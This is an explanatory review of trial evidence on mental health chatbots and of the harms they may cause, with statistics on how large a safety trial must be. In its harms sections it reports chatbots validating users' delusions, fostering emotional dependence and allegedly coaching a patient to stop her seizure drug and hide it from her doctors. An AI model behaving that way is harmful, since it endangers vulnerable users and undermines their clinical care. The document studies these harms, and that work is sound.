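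The same team's second paper on the trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026), gives the scores behind those differences. Over 12 weeks, the average anxiety score of Kai's users fell by only 0.9 points, from 7.2 to 6.3, while it rose by 1.2 points both on the waiting list and in group therapy. More than half of Kai's 2.1-point advantage on anxiety therefore came from the other students getting worse. Depression followed a similar pattern, falling by 0.9 points among Kai's users and rising by 1.0 on the waiting list. Because students were assigned at random, the whole gap still counts in Kai's favour, and Kai may have protected students through a hard few months.

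Group therapy was also a weak comparison. It reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, so Kai's better results are weak evidence that it could match a good therapist. The group sessions lasted 90 minutes and had about 20 people in each. Kai's users spent nearly as long with the chatbot each week, 82 minutes on average, and used it one-on-one. The trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, describes a second experiment that would compare Kai with individual therapy, a much harder test.

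The results look stronger for students who began with more serious symptoms. Among those who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 at the start, 46% of Kai's users scored below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 26% in group therapy and 14% on the waiting list. Three months later the figures were 51%, 38% and 37%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because many students had stopped answering.

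In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025) recruited 124 parents in Hong Kong through school principals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depression scores fell by 1.5 points after the chatbot and 0.7 after the nurse telephone hotline, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they concluded that the two services were comparable.

The trial can't support that conclusion. The parents had few symptoms at the start, averaging just over 5 on the PHQ-9. They filled in the second questionnaire right after their conversation, or when reminded, but the PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the previous two weeks, which a single chat can hardly change. All 62 people in the chatbot group finished, but 21 of the 62 in the hotline group did not, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The chatbot's reference material was about COVID-19 vaccination and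 government rules, so it may have calmed parents mainly by answering practical questions. Failing to find a difference between two small groups also does not show that they are equal. To claim non-inferiority, researchers must fix in advance how much worse the chatbot may be, and recruit enough people to rule out its being any worse than that.

An earlier trial of the chatbot Woebot reported non-inferiority. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* says that Woebot users' depression had improved after four weeks about as much as that of people in a group led by a clinician, but that the trial reported no significance testing.

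### Comparisons with workbooks and other chatbots

Limbic, whose assessment chatbot holds a British device certificate, also makes Limbic Care, a generative AI app that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, tested the app on 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores. For six weeks, 322 had the app and 218 had a digital workbook. Limbic's therapists wrote the workbook to cover the same lessons and exercises, so the two groups differed mainly in the format of the material.

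People given the app opened it 2.4 times as often as the other group opened the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but their anxiety and depression improved no more than the workbook group's did. A company that judged its chatbot by how much people used it, as OpenAI partly did in the A/B tests described earlier, would have called this a clear success. McFadyen and colleagues also found that people who chose to try the app's guided therapy sessions had a larger drop in anxiety. That finding is worth testing in another trial because the people who chose the sessions may have been more determined to get better.

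A small trial of ChatMind provides the most direct evidence on whether a therapeutic chatbot adds anything to a general-purpose one. ChatMind is a generative app that offers solution-focused therapy, a brief approach in which the client looks for small practical steps. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) recruited 185 adults online and analysed data from 147. One group was asked to complete nine sessions with ChatMind in three weeks. Another was asked to discuss whatever was bothering them in nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT, which then ran mostly on GPT-4o. The third group only filled in questionnaires.

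Both chatbots did better than questionnaires alone on the PHQ-9, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither produced a significant benefit on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale, so the PHQ-9 result is fragile. The two chatbots differed by about a fifth of a point on the PHQ-9. The team had planned the trial around a very large effect of 1.24, so it was far too small to prove them equal, but it provides no evidence that ChatMind's therapeutic design helped. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of people completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group.

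Some experts also question whether therapy-specific models in general do better than ChatGPT or Claude, according to JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals. One of them, John Torous, who works in digital psychiatry, thinks the newer general models are quickly getting bigger and safer. A therapeutic chatbot might still be worth having for its crisis procedures or clinical staff, but its maker would have to show that these make a difference.

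Woebot's maker ran a trial to find out whether a generative version of its chatbot would be at least as acceptable as the rule-based one. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, gave one version or the other to 160 adults for two weeks. The trial provides no evidence of whether either version has a clinical benefit, because it did not measure changes in symptoms and had too few participants for statistical comparisons. Satisfaction and users' sense of a bond were almost the same in both groups. The generative version was better at summarising what was troubling people. Users confirmed that it had understood them 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based version.

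The staff also read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their rules, such as the bans on diagnosis and medical advice. They did find four odd replies, including one in which Woebot told a user with a hangover that heavy drinking "can mean having a good time and creating memories", which the rules had not covered. This version of Woebot was also unusually constrained, because software checked every message in both directions and users never dealt with the language model directly.

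Wellbeing chatbots promise something other than symptom relief, and one trial suggests that the two are separate effects. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI wellbeing app among students at several institutions, who used it about three and a half days a week. The app helped them keep up positive feelings such as calm, but it had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger. A maker could cite this trial to support a claim that its app helps people feel calmer, but not a claim that it treats depression.

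### The pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials of fully or partly generative chatbots, including those of Therabot, Limbic Care and the Hong Kong chatbot. The average effect was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59, so it was only just statistically significant. On the PHQ-9, an effect of that size would be between one and a half and two points. For depression alone, the effect was 0.49, which was also significant. The effect on anxiety was 0.43, but results varied so much between trials that it could have been chance.

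Zhang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect would probably fall if someone ran a similar trial in a new setting. It ran from −0.85 to 1.67, or from serious harm to a huge benefit, so we can infer very little from the average about any particular chatbot. As explained earlier, the FDA may accept results from other drugs of the same class as supporting evidence for a new one. Chatbots do not yet behave like a class in that sense, and a maker who cited the average would be relying on other companies' results.

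Only a chatbot's purpose predicted how well it did. Chatbots meant for company and emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, while those meant for a specific task had almost none (0.007). Zhang and colleagues counted a chatbot as task-oriented if it mainly gave information or taught a skill, and their 14 trials include chatbots for practising English and for answering patients' questions before surgery, so this result is not good evidence that companionship works and exercises do not. Human assistance made no detectable difference. Neither did the type of comparator, although 28 of the 44 measured effects came from comparisons with an active alternative, such as reading material or routine care. With so few trials, the analysis could have detected only a large difference.

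Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 14 trials to be at low risk of bias. Nine raised some concerns and five were at high risk. They also estimated that significant results were about three and a half times as likely as other results to appear in their collection, which suggests that disappointing trials often go unpublished, although adjusting for this did not shrink the average effect. They report 6,314 participants in the 14 trials but only 5,469 in all 26 studies in their wider review, so they probably counted some people more than once.

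Two reviews from autumn 2026 found similar effects on depression but different effects on anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers chatbots that deliver CBT and reports an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies and practically none on anxiety (0.03) across eight. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, looked only at university students and found effects of about 0.4 on both, compared with waiting lists or similarly light alternatives. Their anxiety figure comes from only four comparisons. One is the Kai trial, which was far larger than most student trials and found its clearest symptom benefit in anxiety, so it probably explains much of the difference between the reviews. Shao and colleagues rated the certainty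 of their evidence as low.

They also found two trials that compared one chatbot with another. Both tested MYLO, a rule-based program that helps people think through a problem, against ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly reflected people's statements back to them. MYLO did no better than ELIZA. The estimates slightly favoured ELIZA but were too uncertain to show a real difference.

### What the comparator does to the result

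In the trials described above, a chatbot's benefit tends to look smaller when it is compared with a better alternative. The table lists the trials' depression results, starting with the comparators that offered participants least.

| What the other group received | Chatbot | Length of use | Chatbot's advantage on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Therabot | 4 weeks | 3.5 points |
| Waiting list | Kai | 12 weeks | 2.0 points |
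| Questionnaires only | ChatMind | 3 weeks | Effect size of 0.47 |
| Digital workbook | Limbic Care | 6 weeks | No significant difference |
| ChatGPT | ChatMind | 3 weeks | 0.2 points, not significant |
| Nurse hotline | Hong Kong chatbot | Brief contact | 0.7 points, not significant |
| Group therapy | Kai | 12 weeks | About 0.7 points, not clearly significant |

Some of this pattern may come from differences between the trials' participants. Therabot's users started with more severe depression than Kai's, so they had more room to improve. But the same pattern appears within the Kai and ChatMind trials, where randomisation made the groups similar. In both, the chatbot clearly beat doing nothing on the PHQ-9 but did not clearly beat the more active alternative. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes one exception, an earlier trial in which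 Woebot eased depression more than a self-help e-book did, with an effect size of 0.44.

A waiting-list control can exaggerate a chatbot's benefit. People who receive a promising new app expect to feel better, while people told to wait may feel let down, or may put off looking for other help because treatment is coming. Because participants report their own outcomes in a questionnaire, hope and disappointment can both widen the gap between the groups, regardless of what the chatbot says. Researchers have not agreed on a good placebo for a chatbot. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to review what trials have used so far.

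Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is still defensible, though less so now that so many people have a general-purpose chatbot on their phones. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped to create Therabot, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If most of them would otherwise get nothing, what matters to them is whether a chatbot is better than nothing. But for someone deciding today whether to pay for a therapeutic chatbot, the realistic alternative is often a free conversation with ChatGPT, and among these trials only ChatMind's made that comparison.

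### Short trials by interested testers

Depression often returns, so a benefit that fades within weeks is much less useful than a lasting one. Therabot's trial followed people for eight weeks, and the Limbic, ChatMind and Woebot trials ended when treatment did. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, only 7 of the 44 measured effects came from trials with any later follow-up. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a 2024 review by Zhong and colleagues that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months.

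The main evidence to the contrary comes from the Kai trial. Three months after the programme ended, its users were still doing better than the waiting-list group on anxiety, depression and wellbeing. But Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that about 35% of each group had stopped responding by then. Equal dropout is less worrying than unequal dropout, but it can still bias the results. Kai would look more effective than it was if the users who stopped responding were those it hadn't helped, while the people who dropped out of the waiting-list group had recovered and lost interest.

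People with a stake in the product ran nearly all of these trials. Woebot Health's staff tested Woebot, Limbic's staff helped test Limbic Care, and the teams that built Therabot and the Hong Kong chatbot ran those trials. The Kai trial's lead author is the chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to ConsultantLive (2026). ChatMind's trial recruited partly through another wellbeing app from the same parent company. Drug companies also pay for most trials of their own drugs, and a maker's involvement does not make a result false. Limbic published a trial in which its app did not improve symptoms more than a workbook did. The Kai team had an independent assistant carry out the randomisation and kept its data analysts from knowing which treatment each participant had received. But makers choose the comparator, the length and the outcomes, and a company that needs a good result has a strong incentive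 to compare its product with a waiting list and to run the trial for only a few weeks.

Registering a trial before it begins makes some of those choices harder to change later. The Kai team started collecting data in April 2025 and registered on 12 May. The Limbic team invited participants on 5 June 2024 and registered on 10 June. Both registered weeks before the final results were due, so the fault is minor, but the FDA would expect a company seeking authorisation to register before starting.

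Trials have reported harms much more poorly than benefits. Im and Woo's table of 14 studies lists safety as "not reported" for all but one, the study of Therabot. Newer trials have done better. McFadyen and colleagues recorded adverse events in both groups and found no difference, Kuta and colleagues reported no adverse events, and Campellone and colleagues reported no serious ones and none caused by Woebot. But these trials were small and short, and a trial of a few hundred people can easily miss a rare harm.

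### Who took part, and who did not

For some products, the trials support the modest claim that an adult with mild or moderate depression who is willing to use the chatbot will, on average, feel somewhat better after a few weeks than if they had done nothing. That benefit is not trivial, and the FDA authorised Rejoyn on evidence of a benefit that was also modest. But Rejoyn's trial compared it with a sham app, whereas Therabot, Kai and ChatMind showed their clearest benefits for depression against no treatment.

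The volunteers differed from the general public in ways that probably improved the results. They answered adverts for a chatbot, signed up on a website that pays research participants, or received course credit. In the Woebot trial, 80% had already used AI and 20% were concerned about it, compared with 52% in a national poll. About 60% of Therabot's participants had a degree. Someone who distrusts the technology, or who struggles to put a problem into writing, might get much less from the same product.

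The trials also excluded many of the people for whom a mistake would matter most. Kai's trial excluded students with psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts, Limbic's excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Woebot's excluded people who had a suicide plan or had attempted suicide in the past year. Excluding them was responsible, but it means we can't learn from the results how the chatbots would affect them. A chatbot on general release has no such screening unless its maker adds it.

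Teenagers are almost entirely missing from the trials, although many already ask chatbots for mental health advice. Only one of the 26 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed was devoted to adolescents. It followed 84 Chinese pupils aged 11 to 14 who used a chatbot for help with reading in English lessons, and the anxiety it measured was not a mental disorder.

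## What harms must be ruled out, and how many users would that take?

A safety test for a mental health chatbot would have to cover at least five harms: missing or worsening a suicidal crisis, reinforcing delusions, creating emotional dependence, reducing contact with other people, and leading users to delay or stop treatment. Randomised trials show that a chatbot's design can increase signs of dependence. The evidence on suicide and delusions comes mainly from case reports, health records and lawsuits, which can't show how often chatbots cause harm. The most serious harms are rare, so a trial would need tens of thousands of people, or in some cases millions, to rule out a small increase in them.

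Regulators and clinicians have identified similar harms. FDA staff told the agency's advisers in November 2025 that the hazards of a therapeutic chatbot include missing a crisis, misreading symptoms and delivering inadequate therapy. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman wants evaluators to look for suicide, psychosis provoked by the chatbot, and worsening depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress.

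*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorts the harms discussed in 119 articles. The list includes both faulty replies, such as invented facts or a poor response to a crisis, and injuries to people. A safety endpoint should count injured people rather than faulty replies, because many users ignore bad advice and others may come to harm over weeks in which the chatbot writes nothing a reviewer would flag. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* gives compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as examples of such harm.

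| Harm | Events researchers could count | Where they could look |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or worsened suicidal crisis | Suicide attempts, emergency admissions, deaths | Hospital and death records |
| Reinforced delusions | New or worse delusions | Clinical interviews, reports from relatives |
| Dependence | Distress without the chatbot, failed attempts to cut down | Questionnaires, usage logs |
| Less contact with people | A fall in time spent with others | Diaries, questionnaires |
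| Delayed or stopped treatment | Missed referrals, medication stopped without medical advice | Health records |

### Suicidal crises

Many people in a suicidal crisis already talk to chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Out of a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people. The figure measures how many users are in distress, and it would be well above zero even if ChatGPT never harmed anyone, since roughly 1.4% of adults in US government surveys report having made a suicide plan in the past year.

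The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI's own software finds these conversations, and Diel and colleagues point out that nobody has independently verified the results. When a problem is this rare, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. Suppose one user in 1,000 is planning suicide, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags six in every 10,000 other users. It would flag about 0.15% of all users, and two in five of those would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

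OpenAI also estimated that its safety work had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after. Even if ChatGPT failed only one in 1,000 of those 1.5 million people, it would fail 1,500 people a week. Clinicians who graded its replies in difficult conversations agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so a count of bad replies would depend partly on who graded them.

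The most direct accounts of harm come from lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five groups of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI on various grounds in a single week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News) describes another case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. These are one side's allegations. Even if all of them are true, a regulator can't use them to estimate how common such deaths are, because people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

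Chatbot cases have transcripts, a kind of evidence that drug cases usually lack. The boy's father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions, and that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. A transcript can establish what a chatbot wrote and when, but not what would have happened without the chatbot, which trials use a comparison group to find out.

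Chatbots could plausibly harm people in crisis. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can break down in long conversations, and that its filters have sometimes let through material they should have blocked because they rated it as less serious than it was. People in crisis may well have long conversations. This is a good reason to make suicidal crises a safety endpoint, but it doesn't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall.

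### Delusions

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 700,000 people in a billion, with the same uncertainties. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users could plausibly strengthen a false belief. But someone who is becoming psychotic may also talk to a chatbot for hours because they are ill, so finding psychosis and heavy chatbot use together does not show which came first.

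Health records can include harms that users never complain about. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that for 38 patients, the notes suggested that a chatbot had made their illness worse. The most common problems were delusions (11 cases), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). For 32 patients, the notes described uses that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or coping with loneliness.

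We can't turn those 38 cases into a rate of harm. Staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher. But the researchers judged from short notes, and they say their study does not show that chatbots caused the harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, still thinks the evidence is strong enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

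*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports sent to a support group called the Human Line Project. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. Everyone in the sample had come forward because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the study can identify a danger worth investigating but can't measure its size.

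Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognises that something is wrong, appeared 38 percentage points more often in reports by other people than in reports by users themselves. A trial that relied only on participants' questionnaires could therefore miss the people who were most unwell. About 45% of the reports suggested a first episode of mental illness, but this figure is unreliable because the clinicians often disagreed about which cases were first episodes. If it is right, a company could not remove the risk by turning away people with a history of psychosis.

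*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot had supported the delusions. The patient's doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors in the decline, but not the main cause of the psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the existing evidence can't establish that talking to chatbots causes or worsens psychosis. Only seven of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed were mainly about this subject, and no randomised trial has yet tested the question in people at high risk.

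### Dependence

Dependence has the best causal evidence of any harm. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of one language model. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warmer and more personal and others more formal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

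The warmer, "relationship-seeking" versions made people more attached: at the end of each week, their users reported about six points more sadness, on a 100-point scale, at ending their conversations. Some participants also grew sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a formal one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

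The pattern comes from questionnaire answers and falls well short of a diagnosed addiction. The trial compared two styles of chatbot, so it shows that style matters but not how using a chatbot compares with using none. Still, it suggests that companies could reduce dependence by changing the design. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions, and the typical commercial model of 2025 was not much less warm.

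After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health, so there was no sign of a benefit that might have justified the attachment. People enjoyed the warm versions most at the start, and the advantage these versions had in how engaging people found them shrank by 62% between the first conversation and the twentieth. In a separate experiment, a single conversation had no effect on how much people wanted an AI companion a month later. A company that tested its chatbot in one sitting would therefore have seen that people liked it but not that they became attached to it.

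### Less contact with people

The best-known study of chatbots and social life is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less with others.

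Participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot but chose how long to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to talk more. On average, they became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, those changes could have come from the season or a holiday, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Participants averaged about five minutes of use a day, and the maximum was 28, so the study offers little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

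The study randomised something narrower, whether people used a voice or text version of ChatGPT, and those results are also hard to interpret. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, the voice group was less lonely and less dependent than the text group. But voice led people to spend more time with ChatGPT. Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can distort a randomised comparison, because it may remove part of the effect.

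A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed people who had chosen a companion app for themselves. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those still using chatbots intensively spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing, though the links were weak. The researchers measured all three at once, in the second survey, so isolated people may have turned to the app instead of becoming isolated through it.

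*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a small randomised trial that found no such effect. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. So three weeks of light use probably has little effect on the average person's social life. For people who use companions heavily for a year, we have only the weaker, observational evidence.

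### Delayed or stopped treatment

Very little research measures whether chatbots keep people away from treatment. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that a chatbot may delay a patient with worsening depression in reaching a human being. The report on the patient with manic psychosis adds that chatbots may give advice that conflicts with clinical recommendations. Its doctors thought the chatbot had affected the patient's engagement with treatment.

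The most serious allegation concerns a physical illness. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that Bowen Wan's parents allege that, before she died, ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors. A similar conversation about lithium or an antidepressant could also be dangerous, and users of a therapeutic chatbot would be more likely than most people to have one.

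This harm would be fairly easy to study. Researchers could compare how many people in each group of a trial later see a clinician or stop taking prescribed medication. They might find that the chatbot persuades some people to get help sooner. A written warning to see a professional may not prevent this harm. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the FDA's advisers that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed one.

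### When nobody in a trial comes to harm

Companies often report that no serious harm occurred in a trial. How reassuring that is depends on the number of people who used the product. Suppose that a harm affects a fraction *p* of users. The chance that one user escapes it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* users escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

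(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result, known as the rule of three, is the upper 95% confidence bound. Therabot's trial assigned 106 people to the chatbot. If none of them had suffered a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still have been as high as 3/106, or 2.8%.

| Users, with no cases among them | Highest rate still plausible |
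|---|---|
| 106 | 2.8%, or about 1 in 35 |
| 1,500 | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The rule's bound applies only to the people in the trial and the period for which researchers followed them, so it does not cover the high-risk people whom the trials excluded. A trial that finds no harm over eight weeks also does little to rule out harm that takes six months to develop. Among the reports to the Human Line Project that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months.

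The rule also holds only if researchers notice every case. Alison Darcy, who founded Woebot, writes in the American Academy's publication that more than 1.5 million people used the chatbot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. This would put the rate below 1 in 500,000. But about 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, 17 or 18 of 1.5 million people would die by suicide each month, whether or not they used a chatbot. Such deaths would count as serious adverse events, and the company could not count those that nobody reported to it, so it almost certainly missed some, even with a safety committee and trained staff. Its safety record may still be good.

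### Comparing two groups

Some harms also happen without a chatbot, so a trial shouldn't require that none occur. If 30,000 Americans used a harmless chatbot for a year, about four would be expected to die by suicide anyway. Researchers would need to know whether these harms were more common with the chatbot than without it, which requires a comparison group and many more participants.

The usual approximate formula for the number of people in each group is:

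*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate of the harm without the chatbot and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real (80% power). The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so small differences require very large trials.

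| Rate without the chatbot | Rate with the chatbot | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 4,700 |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 86,000 |
| 14 in 100,000 | 28 in 100,000 | 168,000 |
| 14 in 100,000 | 15 in 100,000 | 23 million |

The last two rows use the yearly US suicide rate. A trial would need to follow about 336,000 people for a year to have a good chance of detecting that a chatbot had doubled its users' risk of suicide. Suicide deaths are therefore too rare to be the main endpoint of a trial before release. Suicide attempts and emergency admissions are more common, but they are an imperfect guide to deaths.

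Researchers could also reduce the number of participants needed by enrolling people at higher risk. To detect a chatbot that raises the rate of suicide attempts by half, a trial needs about 15,600 people in each group if 0.5% of participants would have made an attempt anyway, but about 1,470 if 5% would have. Excluding people at risk therefore makes this kind of harm much harder to find.

### One in 100,000

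A harm that affects one in 100,000 users a year will probably never occur in a product with a few thousand users, but it would affect more than 10,000 people a year in a chatbot with over a billion weekly users. If the rate were one in 100,000 users a week, the chatbot would cause over half a million cases a year.

Detecting one additional suicide a year for every 100,000 users would take a trial with 23 million people in each group, as the last row of the table above shows. So a general-purpose chatbot with a billion users could in principle cause 10,000 deaths a year through an effect that no ordinary clinical trial could detect. An ordinary trial also could not detect a benefit of the same size, with 10,000 lives saved a year. The possibility of an undetected harm this small per user is therefore a weak argument for keeping a chatbot off the market, unless there is some reason to think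 that harm is more likely than benefit.

A reasonable standard also depends on the number of users. If 5,000 patients used a therapeutic chatbot on prescription, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would affect about five of them. The same rate would be catastrophic in a general-purpose chatbot with many millions of users, because it would harm 1,000 people for every million.

### How drug regulators handle rare harms

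Drug regulators don't expect trials before approval to find every rare harm. Their main international guideline on the subject, ICH E1, was issued in 1994 by a body in which regulators and drug companies agree common standards. It covers drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, so it is a fair comparison for a chatbot that treats mild or moderate depression. Under this guideline, regulators expect about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year.

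By the rule of three, 1,500 people with no cases would rule out a harm that affects more than 1 in 500. The guideline uses the same calculation for the 100 people who take the drug for a year, and its standard allows for a serious harm with a yearly rate as high as 3%. Chatbot makers have not met even these modest requirements. The largest trial in the previous section randomised 995 people, only some of whom used the chatbot, and the programme lasted 12 weeks.

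ICH E1 also calls for more people or longer studies in some cases, such as when the benefit is small, when a harm may grow more frequent or severe over time, or when a drug might add to an already significant background rate of illness or death. A chatbot for depression could meet all three conditions. The average benefit in trials is modest, clinicians suspect that the risk builds up over weeks of use, and people with depression already have a raised risk of suicide. A regulator who applied these criteria to such a chatbot would probably ask for more than 1,500 users.

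Even trials with the usual number of participants can miss a serious problem, as happened with antidepressants. In 2004, the FDA pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and teenagers. Experts at Columbia University reclassified the possible suicidal events without knowing which participants had taken a drug. About 4% of the young people on antidepressants had shown suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. None had died by suicide. That October, the agency ordered its strongest warning for the drugs' labels.

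Only one of the trials had shown a statistically significant increase by itself. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 people in each group, and the average trial had fewer than 200 people in total. The increase appeared in the adverse event reports, once experts had classified them all in the same way, but not in the answers to the depression scales' questions about suicidal thoughts. A chatbot maker who relied on the last question of the PHQ-9 to detect suicidal thoughts could miss a similar increase.

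Researchers could pool chatbot trials in the same way, but only if the trials defined harms alike and recorded them in both groups. Many trials so far have not reported harms at all.

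## How should a trial of a chatbot be designed?

A good trial of a therapeutic chatbot would compare it with another program that seems equally promising, follow people's symptoms and daily lives for months after treatment, and include some people with suicidal thoughts under close supervision. It would need several hundred participants, because a chatbot's advantage over a good alternative is likely to be small. The FDA's outside advisers asked for most of these features in November 2025, when they discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot. They wanted far more evidence for one sold without a prescription.

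### Comparators

The comparator determines what a trial can prove.

| What the other group receives | What a better result for the chatbot would show |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | Having the chatbot is better than waiting, for whatever reason |
| Sham chatbot | The therapy itself helps, beyond the effect of talking to a program |
| Rule-based app | The chatbot is better than a more predictable product |
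| General-purpose chatbot | The chatbot is better than what many people already use |
| Human care | The chatbot is better than a therapist or clinic |

Advisers disagreed most about using a waiting list as the control. In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), Ray Dorsey, a neurologist on the committee, said that a waiting list "is not an adequate control" and makes a treatment look better than it is. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health who consults for a chatbot company, told the committee that the choice of control depends on the product's purpose. If a maker wants only to offer something better than waiting, a comparison with waiting may be appropriate. That is reasonable for a clinic with a long queue. But a maker who claims that its therapy treats depression should have to show that patients improve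 because of the therapy, and not just because of the hope and attention that come with a new app.

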